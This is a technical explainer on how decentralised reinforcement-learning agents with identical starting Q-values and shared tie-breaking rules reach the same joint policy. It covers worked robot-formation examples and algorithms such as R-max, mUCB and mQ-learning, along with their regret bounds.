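# How decentralised reinforcement learners with identical starting values reach the same joint policy

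## What does it mean for agents to coordinate without a central controller?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward for the immediate result. By repeating this many times, it learns which actions bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in an automated warehouse, learn in the same environment, where the effect of each agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

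When the agents share a goal, the simplest design is a central controller, a program that sees everything and sends every agent its instructions. Many systems have no natural place for such a program. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that control in robot teams lies with the separate robots to begin with, and that if one robot fails, the rest can take over some of its work. A central controller would also need fast and reliable links to every machine.

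The alternative is to give every agent its own copy of the calculation that the controller would perform. Each agent works out the best action for the whole team and then carries out only its own part. If all the copies produce the same answer, the agents coordinate without orders or messages. Whether the copies agree depends in part on whether they start with the same values.

### The problem for a single agent

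A state describes the environment at one moment, for example the positions of all the robots on a floor. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and the agent receives a reward $r$. If the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

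The agent's aim is a large total reward over time, not a large reward at the next step. The usual total is the discounted return,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once and as 7.29 if it comes three steps later. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it can also stand for growing uncertainty about the future.

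The Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally from then on. These values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big]$$

The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent with the whole table of $Q^*$ would not need to plan. It could look up the current state and take the action with the highest value, which is known as acting greedily. In practice an agent has only estimates of these values, which are also called Q-values.

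### A team with one reward

With several agents, the environment's response depends on all of their actions together. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists the action each agent chooses at one step. A joint policy gives a joint action, or a probability for each possible joint action, in every state.

A team Markov game is a sequential problem of this kind in which all agents receive the same reward. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, define it by a set of agents, a finite set of states, a set of actions for each agent, one reward function for the whole team, the transition probabilities and a discount factor. Their definition requires only that the agents share the same *expected* reward, so if the measurements are noisy, two agents may receive different numbers at the same step even though they share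 a goal. The rest of this section considers the simplest case, in which every agent receives exactly the same number.

If one controller chose the whole joint action, the team would act as a single agent. The game would then become an ordinary MDP, called the induced MDP, with the same states, rewards and transition probabilities. The best return in the induced MDP equals the best return that any joint policy can achieve in the game, and some optimal joint policy is deterministic, meaning that it assigns one joint action to each state (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). This relation goes back to work by Craig Boutilier in 1996. Designers of neural-network teams still start from the same reduction, as in *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026), where the single agent's action space is the product of the team members' action sets.

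Every team Markov game has a deterministic optimal joint policy, which picks one joint action in each state. A joint action is a list with one entry per agent, so agent 1 can take the first entry, agent 2 the second, and so on. In principle, then, some set of individual policies does as well as the best controller could. The theorem does not explain how agents that each choose alone come to pick entries from the same list.

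The reduction enlarges the action space. In the predator-prey experiments from *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif, Hajji et al., 2026), each agent has five actions, so a team of two has 25 joint actions in every state. A team of ten would have almost ten million.

### Learning the value of joint actions

The agents do not know the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance, so they cannot solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, replaces the unknown expectation with samples from experience. For the induced MDP the learner keeps one number for each state and joint action. Whenever the team plays $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the learner changes one entry:

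$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \,\big]$$

The new sample, $r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')$, is the reward just received plus the discounted current estimate of the best joint action's value in the next state. The term in brackets is this sample minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ ($0 < \alpha \le 1$) sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate.

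Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The sample is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the new estimate is $4 + 0.25 \times (10 - 4) = 5.5$. With $\alpha = 1$, it would be 10 regardless of the old estimate, and with $\alpha$ close to 0, it would stay close to 4.

A single learner's estimates converge to the true values under conditions that Buşoniu and colleagues list. The learner must store a separate value for each state and action, and it must keep trying every action in every state. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that it eventually settles. A rate of $1/k$ at the $k$-th update of an entry meets both requirements. To keep trying every action, the learner must sometimes explore,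 that is, choose something other than its current best action. A common method is to act at random with a small probability and greedily otherwise.

A central controller would run this update once and then issue the joint action with the highest value. Without a controller, every agent runs the update on its own table. Agent $i$ then chooses its action by the rule

$$\pi_i(s) = \arg\max_{a_i} \; \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},a_{i+1},\dots,a_n} Q(s,\mathbf{a})$$

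For each of its own actions, the agent finds the value the team would get if the other agents chose the best actions to go with it. It then takes the action with the highest value. The result is the same as finding the best joint action in the table and playing its own part.

### What "decentralised" covers

Researchers use "decentralised" for several arrangements. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) uses a common classification that separates training from execution, when the agents use what they have learned. The most common methods pool information during training but let each agent act on its own information afterwards. Other methods centralise both phases, and some centralise neither.

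Agents that each update a private table need no central controller for computation, since no machine collects the data or issues commands during training or execution. However, an agent can run the joint update only if it sees the state, the reward and the actions of all its teammates, which is the same information a central learner would need. The scheme's usefulness therefore depends on what the agents can observe.

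Most algorithms assume that every agent sees the exact state, but they differ in what an agent observes about the others. Among the algorithms that Buşoniu and colleagues survey, some require an agent to observe the others' actions, some require both their actions and their rewards, and some require neither. Observing the others' rewards adds no information when every agent receives the same reward, but it does when the rewards are noisy or the goals differ. Because all agents choose at the same time, an agent can see its teammates' actions only after the step is over.

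Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, order these assumptions by how much the agents know. In the first setting, agents know their own rewards and the transition probabilities from the start and can see what the others do. In the second, they lack that prior knowledge and must learn from experience, but can still see the others' actions. In the third, they cannot see those actions and may not know that other agents exist.

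What an agent can observe limits what kind of learner it can be. Claus and Boutilier (1998) named two kinds in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. A joint-action learner estimates a value for every joint action, using records of what the whole team did and the reward that followed. An independent learner estimates values only for its own actions, using only records of those actions and the rewards that followed.

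With two agents and two actions each, a joint-action learner stores four values and an independent learner stores two. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners also differ from the agents above in how they use their table. Each one counts how often its partner has played each action, uses those frequencies as a forecast, and calculates the expected value of each of its own actions. An agent following the greedy rule makes no forecast and in effect assumes that its partner will play the matching part of the best joint action. Atif and colleagues treat how agents use the table as a separate design choice, and compare agents that average over the partner's actions with agents that have the same kind of table but act on the best joint action.

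### Two robots and an obstacle

Buşoniu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two mobile robots that travel side by side and must get past an obstacle without breaking formation. Each can go left, straight on or right. As they approach the obstacle, the Q-values of their nine joint actions are as follows.

| | Agent 2 left | Agent 2 straight | Agent 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 left** | 10 | −5 | 0 |
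| **Agent 1 straight** | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **Agent 1 right** | −10 | −5 | 10 |

If both agents go left or both go right, they clear the obstacle in formation, which is worth 10. If agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right, they pass on opposite sides of it, which breaks the formation and is worth 0. Every other combination ends in a collision.

Suppose both robots have learned this table perfectly. Under the greedy rule, agent 1 compares the most each action can bring: 10 for left if agent 2 also goes left, −5 for straight on, and 10 for right if agent 2 also goes right. Left and right tie, and agent 2's calculation ends in the same tie. If agent 1 then picks right and agent 2 picks left, they steer into each other and receive −10, even though both tables and both calculations are correct.

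If each robot breaks the tie with its own fair coin, the four combinations of left and right are equally likely, and the average value is $(10 + 0 - 10 + 10)/4 = 2.5$. A controller that tossed one coin for the pair would get 10 every time. Garrido-Merchán notes that a policy that is optimal for the controller may correlate the agents' choices in a way that separate random choices cannot reproduce.

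Averaging over the partner's actions does not help the robots coordinate either. If agent 1 treats agent 2's three actions as equally likely, its average reward is about 1.7 for left, −1.7 for right and −6.7 for straight on, so it goes left. The same calculation leads agent 2 to go right. This avoids ties and crashes, but the robots split up every time and receive 0.

The trouble in the greedy case comes entirely from the tie. If the value of "both right" were 9 instead of 10, each robot would find "both left" on its own and play it. Team Q-learning, one algorithm in the survey, relies on this by assuming that the best joint action is unique, which Buşoniu and colleagues say is rarely true. Even without a tie, both robots' tables must have the same best entry. Suppose agent 1's table has 10 for "both left" and 9.9 for "both right", while agent 2's table has the reverse. Each table is within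 0.1 of the true values and has a single best joint action, yet agent 1 goes left, agent 2 goes right, and the formation breaks.

To coordinate without a central controller, agents need equal value tables, or at least tables that rank the same joint action first, and they must also break ties between joint actions in the same way. If they start with the same values and then learn separately, what keeps their tables equal, and what could make them differ? When equal tables contain a tie, how does each agent choose its part of the same joint action?

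## Why do separate learners with identical starting values stay in agreement?

Agents are in lockstep when their Q-tables are exactly equal at every step. They can stay in lockstep without a controller or messages, because each agent's table depends only on its starting values, its formulas and its experience. If all three are the same for every agent, the agents all do the same calculation and their tables cannot differ.

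### The proof

Let $Q_i^t$ be agent $i$'s table just before step $t$. All agents use the same choice rule $f$, which takes a table and a state and returns the joint action with the highest value. If several joint actions tie, $f$ returns the one that comes first in a list that every agent holds. Such a list is one kind of tie-breaking rule. The claim is that

$$Q_1^t = Q_2^t = \dots = Q_n^t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

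The proof is by induction. The tables are equal at the start, and if they are equal before one step, they are equal before the next.

1. Before the first step the tables are equal, because every agent filled its table with the same numbers.
2. Suppose the tables are equal before step $t$, and call the common table $Q^t$. Every agent observes the state $s_t$ and computes $f(Q^t, s_t)$. The same function with the same inputs gives every agent the same joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$.
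3. Each agent plays its own entry of $\mathbf{a}_t$, so the team plays $\mathbf{a}_t$.
4. Every agent receives the same reward $r_t$ and observes the same next state $s_{t+1}$.
5. Each agent adds $\alpha_t \big[ r_t + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^t(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}') - Q^t(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) \big]$ to its entry for $(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$ and leaves all other entries alone. Every quantity in this expression is the same for all agents, so the tables are equal before step $t+1$.

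The tables are equal at the first step (line 1), and if they are equal at any step, they are equal at the next (lines 2 to 5), so they are always equal. Each line depends on a condition that the designer has to ensure.

| Condition | Line that uses it |
|---|---|
| All agents start with the same table | 1 |
| All agents observe the exact state | 2 and 4 |
| All agents use the same deterministic choice rule, including the rule for ties | 2 |
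| Every agent carries out its own part | 3 |
| All agents receive the same reward | 4 |
| All agents use the same learning rate, discount factor and update formula | 5 |

The environment and the reward may be random, provided that every agent receives the same sampled reward. The learning rate may change over time, for example with the number of times the team has visited an entry, since agents whose values stay equal also have equal counts. The argument also applies beyond Q-learning, because any memory that starts the same for all agents and is updated by the same deterministic formula stays equal for the same reason.

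Unlike the rest, the condition in line 3 affects whether the tables are correct, not whether they are equal. Suppose a robot's motor jams and it goes straight when it meant to go left, and no robot notices. All the robots still enter the reward under the joint action they had calculated, so their tables remain equal. But the entry is wrong, because the reward came from a different joint action.

The proof also does not show that the values in the tables are accurate. Agents that stay in agreement can repeat a poor joint action indefinitely, so they must also explore to find a good one.

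### Learning from actions that nobody sees

A joint-action learner needs its teammates' actions to identify which table entry to update. In lockstep, it can work these out from its own table without observing its teammates. Each agent computes the whole joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ to find its own part, and its teammates compute the same one.

Suppose the two robots facing the obstacle practise the same manoeuvre repeatedly. They cannot see each other, but both receive the common reward after every attempt. Each attempt ends after one joint action, so the new sample is simply the reward, with no next-state value to add. Every entry in both tables starts at 20, and the learning rate is 0.5. The shared list orders joint actions by agent 1's action and then by agent 2's, each in the order left, straight on, right.

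On the first attempt all nine joint actions tie at 20. The list begins with "both left", so each robot goes left. The reward is 10, and both robots change their entry for "both left" to $20 + 0.5 \times (10 - 20) = 15$. On the second attempt the other eight entries still tie at 20, and the first of them on the list is "agent 1 left, agent 2 straight". The robots collide, receive −5 and lower that entry to $20 + 0.5 \times (-5 - 20) = 7.5$. On the third attempt both robots choose "agent 1 left, agent 2 right", the first entry on the list that is still at 20.

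| Attempt | Joint action in both calculations | Reward | Old value | New value in both tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | left, straight | −5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 3 | left, right | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Agent 1 went left three times and received rewards of 10, −5 and 0. An independent learner would record all three under "left", and the rewards for that action would seem erratic. Agent 1 records each reward under a different joint action, even though it never observed agent 2's actions.

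The robots try the remaining six joint actions on attempts 4 to 9. After that, "both left" and "both right" are at 15 and every other entry is at 10 or below. On the tenth attempt, the list order breaks the tie in favour of "both left", and that entry falls to 12.5. "Both right" is now the highest, so the robots choose it next. They go on alternating between the two, always moving in the same direction as each other, and earn 10 each time.

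The reconstruction fails if the tables differ. Wang, Shih and Chang (2026), in *DCM Bandits*, call this failure miscoordination, meaning that players receive the same reward but credit it to different joint actions. They study recommendation systems in which several players each supply one component of every item in a ranked list, and all see the same clicks. The players avoid miscoordination by the same induction. If they have made the same choices so far, their statistics are equal, so they make the same next choice.

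### The same argument in distributed computing

Designers of reliable computer systems have long relied on this reasoning when they run copies of a service on several processors to keep it running if machines fail. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, explains that all working copies produce the same output if they start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order, and handle each request with a deterministic computation.

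Each learner's table corresponds to the state of the machine, and each new observation and reward corresponds to a request. Order matters here too. If an entry starts at 20 and the learning rate is 0.5, rewards of 10 and then 0 bring it to 15 and then 7.5, while the same rewards in reverse order bring it to 10 and leave it there.

The copies need a communication protocol to receive the same requests in the same order, and much of Schneider's tutorial deals with such protocols. Agents in a team with a common reward and a visible state don't need one, because the environment gives every agent the same states and rewards in the same order.

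Schneider also describes a program that breaks the principle. A controller reads a changing sensor inside its own loop, so its output depends on how fast the loop runs. The fix is to have a separate process read the sensor and send the value to the controller as a request. A learner that measures its own reward with its own noisy sensor has the same defect, so its table drifts away from the other learners' tables.

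With $2t+1$ copies of a service, the majority answer is right even if $t$ machines produce arbitrary errors. Copying a learner across a team doesn't give this protection. Each agent computes the whole joint action but controls only its own part, so its teammates cannot outvote an agent that has gone wrong.

### Exploring without random choices

If each agent explores at random with its own random numbers, one agent can depart from the joint action that the others calculated, and line 2 of the proof fails. The agents therefore need a deterministic way to explore.

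One such way is optimism, which treats every untested action as excellent until experience shows otherwise. The robots' starting value of 20 was higher than any reward they could receive, so each untested joint action looked better than every tested one, and the greedy rule made the robots try all nine.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) built a single-agent algorithm, R-max, on this idea. R-max is model-based, so it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and plans with those estimates instead of keeping a table of Q-values.

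1. The agent builds a model in which every action in every state pays $R_{\max}$, the highest possible reward, and leads to an invented state where every action pays $R_{\max}$ for ever. It marks every pair of state and action as unknown.
2. It computes the best plan for the next $T$ steps according to the model and follows it.
3. After each action it records which state came next. The first time it tries a pair, it also replaces $R_{\max}$ in the model with the reward it received.
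4. When a pair has enough recorded outcomes, the agent marks it as known and replaces the invented transition with the observed frequencies. It then plans again.

The agent always follows the best plan in its model and never explores on purpose. If the plan stays among known pairs, the model is accurate there and the plan earns close to the best possible reward. If the plan leads to an unknown pair, the agent gathers data on it. The number of pairs is finite, so the agent can discover new ones only for a limited time.

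R-max evaluates a policy by its average reward per step instead of its discounted return. The mixing time $T$ is the number of steps after which the best policy's average reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run level. With probability at least $1-\delta$, R-max comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best average reward that policies with this mixing time can achieve. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states $N$, the number of actions, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

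R-max requires at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ outcomes for each pair, which is polynomial but can still be very large. With two states, a mixing time of 5, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it requires at least 512,000 visits to every pair.

*Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2003) extends R-max to teams. Earlier methods for teams guaranteed at best that the agents would converge eventually, and many could settle on an inferior joint policy. In the paper's Case 1, all agents share an ordering of the joint actions, and each runs its own copy of R-max on the induced MDP. The copies start with identical models, choose the same joint action and receive the same reward, so their models remain identical. The team therefore behaves like a single R-max learner and has the same guarantee. Since each agent can work out the others' actions, it does not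 need to observe them.

The agents need the common order because planning can end in a tie, and R-max may then choose any of the best actions. If every agent picks the tied action that comes first in the order, the algorithm is deterministic. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that the agents know they share a goal, know how many agents there are, recognise every state, know $R_{\max}$ and all run the same algorithm. Their Cases 2 to 6 require the agents to know less about one another and about the game, but learning takes longer.

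### Bandits with a common reward

A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem with a single state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. Without state transitions, it is easier to see how much reward learners lose by staying in agreement. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with playing the best joint policy from the start.

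*Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) presents mUCB, an algorithm for players who all receive the same reward and cannot see one another's actions. The players start with a sequence, agreed beforehand, that covers every joint action once. With two players and three arms each, the sequence takes nine rounds. Player 1 plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and player 2 plays 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Because each player knows the schedule, it knows which pair of arms produced each reward.

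From then on, every player computes an index for each joint action $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\eta_{\mathbf{a}} = \hat\mu_{\mathbf{a}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\mathbf{a}}}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average reward from $\mathbf{a}$ so far and $n_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the number of times the team has played it. The players set $\delta = 1/t^2$ in round $t$. The square root is a margin for uncertainty, which is large for joint actions the team has rarely played and grows slowly while the team does not play them. Each player finds the joint action with the highest index and plays its own part of it. In a tie, all players choose the joint action that comes first in the order the robots used above, which compares player 1's arm first. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", the usual name for an index of this kind.

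All players have the same averages and the same counts, so they have the same indices. Chang and colleagues prove that the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$3\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \Delta_{\mathbf{a}} + \sum_{\mathbf{a}:\,\Delta_{\mathbf{a}}>0} \frac{(6+4\sqrt2)\,\log T}{\Delta_{\mathbf{a}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the difference between the average reward of the best joint action and that of $\mathbf{a}$. The regret grows with the logarithm of $T$, which is also the slowest growth that a single bandit learner can achieve.

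The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so in the obstacle example we rescale −10 to 0 and 10 to 1 and treat the rescaled values as average rewards. For robots that start without knowing these averages but share a tie-breaking rule, the bound on total loss is then about 1,020 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,520 after a million. Robots that know the true averages but break the tie between left and right with separate coins eventually do worse. They lose 0.375 per round on average, which comes to 3,750 after 10,000 rounds and 375,000 after a million.

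Chang and colleagues also ran simulations of 100,000 rounds, repeating them ten times. The regret of mUCB grew logarithmically, in line with the theorem. When each player instead used a standard single-player algorithm and ignored the others, regret grew in proportion to time.

### Q-learning with several states

With several states, the agents must also learn where their actions lead. *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (Xu, Bi and Chang, 2026) extends the bandit result to this case for agents that share a reward and cannot see one another's actions. The agents learn in episodes of $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, so the total reward from an episode is at most $H$. The algorithm, mQ-learning, keeps a separate table $Q_h$ for each step $h$ because the value of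 a joint action depends on how many steps remain.

Every agent sets every entry to $H$ at the start. At each step the agents choose the joint action with the highest value, and in a tie the one that comes first in the shared order. They then update its entry:

$$Q_h(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha_t\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + b_t\,\big]$$

$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}, \qquad b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}}, \qquad V_h(s) = \min\{H,\ \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_h(s,\mathbf{a})\}$$

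Here $t$ counts the visits to this entry, $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The term $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, which never exceeds $H$, the maximum total reward in an episode. The bonus $b_t$ raises the estimated values of rarely tried joint actions and shrinks as visits accumulate. Together with the high starting values, it keeps every estimate at or above the true value with high probability, so the agents do not discard the best joint action because of a few unlucky samples.

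The proof above shows that the agents' tables stay equal in every run, whatever random events occur, because the visit count, learning rate, bonus, reward and next state are the same for every agent. Xu and colleagues state the argument in a few lines and remark that "no probabilistic argument is required".

On the first visit to an entry, $\alpha_1 = (H+1)/(H+1) = 1$, so the update erases the common starting value, which therefore affects the estimates only temporarily. The starting value makes the agents try untested joint actions, and because all entries tie at $H$, the shared order decides which one they try first.

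### Why the team learns as fast as a central learner

The update, the bonus and the learning rate come from the single-agent algorithm in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018). In a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, so this one is within a factor of $H$ of the best possible.

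One of their findings, that random exploration can be extremely slow, helps explain the design of mQ-learning. For Q-learning that starts with all values at zero and explores at random, they cite a lower bound on regret of order $\min\{T, A^{H/2}\}$. With nine actions and a horizon of 20, $A^{H/2}$ is about 3.5 billion, so regret can keep growing in proportion to time for billions of steps. Optimistic starting values are therefore useful even to an agent learning alone.

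With a learning rate of $1/t$, every past sample counts equally, including early ones that relied on poor estimates of the next state. Earlier bounds for such learners grew exponentially with the horizon. The rate $(H+1)/(H+t)$ gives recent samples more weight. With a horizon of 20, the tenth visit to an entry has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.1.

For a team, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and Xu and colleagues obtain the same order, $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$. The rates match because a central learner running the single-agent algorithm on the joint actions, with the same tie-breaking rule and the same random events, would hold the same table as each agent at every step and choose the same joint actions as the team. The team therefore has exactly the same regret as the central learner. Wang and colleagues left a central benchmark out of their experiments because their decentralised algorithm already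 keeps the same statistics.

The regret also doesn't depend on how the joint action is divided among the agents. Xu and colleagues note that splitting one agent with four actions into two agents with two actions each leaves the regret unchanged. Jin and colleagues also have a version of the algorithm whose bonus depends on the observed variance, with regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$. Agents with a common reward would compute the same variances, so they would stay in agreement under this version too.

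### The price of the joint table

The joint table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three actions each, two agents have $3^2 = 9$ joint actions and four agents have $3^4 = 81$. In the worst case every learner, including a central one, has to try all of them. Unless the designer knows something about how the agents' actions combine, the results of 80 joint actions give no information about the 81st, which may be the best.

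Xu and colleagues illustrate how many episodes learning takes with 10 states, a horizon of 20 and three actions per agent. They say the team's loss falls below 0.1 per episode after about $10^5$ episodes with two agents and about $10^6$ with four. Their regret bound does not support episode counts this low. Dividing the bound by the number of episodes $K$, with $T = KH$, gives a loss of $\sqrt{H^5SA/K}$ per episode. For two agents, this reaches 0.1 only after about $3 \times 10^{10}$ episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

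| Agents | Joint actions | Table entries held by each agent | Episodes until the bound reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1,800 | $2.9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 4 | 81 | 16,200 | $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 11.8 million | $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ |

The bound describes the worst case, so a real team may learn much faster. Xu and colleagues give no derivation for their figures, but the ratio between them is more reliable than the figures themselves. Going from two agents to four multiplies the number of joint actions by nine and the number of episodes by roughly nine or ten.

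Learning in lockstep takes more memory and computation than learning centrally. Ten agents in lockstep store ten identical tables where a central learner stores one, and each agent searches all 59,049 joint actions at every step to find its own action.

The data problem is commonly called the "curse of multiple agents". *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) traces it to methods that estimate the agents' Q-values directly, because the number of Q-values is exponential in the number of agents. Assuming some structure can avoid the problem. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (Chang and Lu, 2025) assumes that the average reward of each joint action is a linear function of $d$ known features, which every player sees. The players stay in agreement as before, but they only have to estimate $d$ numbers, and every joint action they play helps them estimate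 all of them. The regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow with the number of joint actions. The players must still compute an index for every joint action in each round, so the assumption saves data but not computation.

Another option is to settle for less than the best joint policy. The Q-FTRL algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs data that grows only linearly with the number of agents, if their action sets are of similar size. It finds an equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. For a team, an equilibrium can be far from the best policy. In the obstacle example, suppose agent 1 goes left with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 1/3, and each otherwise goes right. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, yet the pair earns 3.3 on average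 instead of 10.

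## What happens if starting values or learning rates differ?

For agents in lockstep, a common starting value makes their tables equal, and if it is high enough, it also makes them try every joint action. The tables are equal as long as they all start with the same numbers, even zeros, but exploration depends on the numbers being high, whether or not they are the same. The two robots at the obstacle could therefore start with equal tables whose values are too low to make them try every joint action, or with different tables whose values are high enough.

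Suppose both tables start at 0 and the shared list puts "agent 1 left, agent 2 right" first. All nine joint actions tie, so the robots take the first one on the list, pass on opposite sides of the obstacle and receive 0. The update leaves the entry at 0, so the tie remains. The tables stay equal, but the robots never try another joint action.

Suppose robot 1 starts every entry at 20 and robot 2 starts every entry at 30. The learning rate is 0.5, the list begins with "both left" as before, and neither robot can see the other. Both starting values exceed every possible reward, so the robots try all nine joint actions in the same order. They also agree on attempts 10 to 12, although their tables have never been equal. After attempt 12, their choices diverge.

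| Attempt | Best joint action in robot 1's table | Best joint action in robot 2's table | What they do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | left, left | left, left | left, left | 10 |
| 13 | right, right | left, right | right, right | 10 |
| 14 | left, left | right, right | left, right | 0 |
| 15 | right, right | left, left | right, left | −10 |

By attempt 13, robot 2's entry for "left, right" has fallen only from 30 to 15. It ties with "right, right" and comes earlier on the list, so robot 2 selects it. Robot 2 goes right in either case, so the attempt succeeds, but it records the reward of 10 under "left, right", which the robots did not play. On the next attempt the robots break formation, and on the one after that they collide.

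### How high should the starting value be?

Greedy agents with high starting values explore fully only if those values are at least as high as the value of the best joint action. Suppose "both right" pays 6 instead of 10 and comes first on the list. With a starting value of 5 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first attempt raises that entry to 5.5. Every untried entry is still at 5, so the robots keep going right and never discover that "both left" pays 10. A starting value of 10 or more prevents this.

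Designers rarely know the best value, but they often know a ceiling. In an episodic task with rewards of at most 1 it is the horizon $H$, the starting value that mQ-learning shares with the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. In a discounted task with rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the ceiling is

$$R_{\max} + \gamma R_{\max} + \gamma^2 R_{\max} + \dots = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the largest reward is 1, a starting value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is ten times that reward when $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred times when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) compared this start with a start of zero for two agents, each exploring grid worlds alone. The high start improved exploration for both, but they still explored much less efficiently than the paper's own agent, which did not rely on a high start.

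*The many faces of optimism* (2008) mentions an earlier proof that Q-learning with high enough starting values converges to a near-optimal solution. But high starting values make training take longer, according to that paper and *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), which is about a program that learns the sliding-tile game 2048.

The size of that price follows from the update rule. If an entry starts at $q_0$ and every visit pays $r$ and ends the task, then after $k$ visits the estimate is

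$$r + (1-\alpha)^k (q_0 - r)$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, lockstep robots that start at 20 play the seven inferior joint actions 35 times in total before all seven entries drop below 10. If they start at 1,000, they play them 280 times, so a starting value fifty times as high leads to eight times as many inferior plays. In tasks with many steps the correction is slower, because each new sample includes an estimate for the next state, which may still be too high.

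A high start is not always better for a single learner. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies agents that cannot always observe their rewards, and its method did better with starting values of −10 than with optimistic ones. The paper's explanation is that a high start can worsen Q-learning's tendency to overestimate. The same low start made four competing methods significantly worse, and most of the time they settled too early for small coins placed as distractions. The paper's method works from a low start because it learns a second set of functions to direct its exploration.

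Designers can therefore move the exploration job elsewhere. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) adds a bonus to each estimate,

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts past visits and $C$ and $M$ are constants. The agent uses $Q^+$ both to choose actions and to value the next state. With $C = 20$, an untried action counts as 20 even in a table of zeros. The paper developed the bonus for neural networks, whose high starting values soon disappear in training, but it would also suit a team in lockstep, whose equal counts give every agent the same bonus. Their common starting value then only has to be common. It can even be low, as it must be for Distributed Q-learning, an algorithm for independent learners.

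### How a starting difference fades

Suppose the designer fails to give two agents the same starting values, but the agents see each other's actions, receive the same rewards and use the same learning rate. The update rule alone then determines what happens to the difference between their tables, $D = Q_1 - Q_2$. When the team plays $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, both agents update the same entry with the same reward and next state. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the reward:

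$$D_{\text{new}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = (1-\alpha)\,D(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\gamma\Big[\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_1(s',\mathbf{a}') - \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_2(s',\mathbf{a}')\Big]$$

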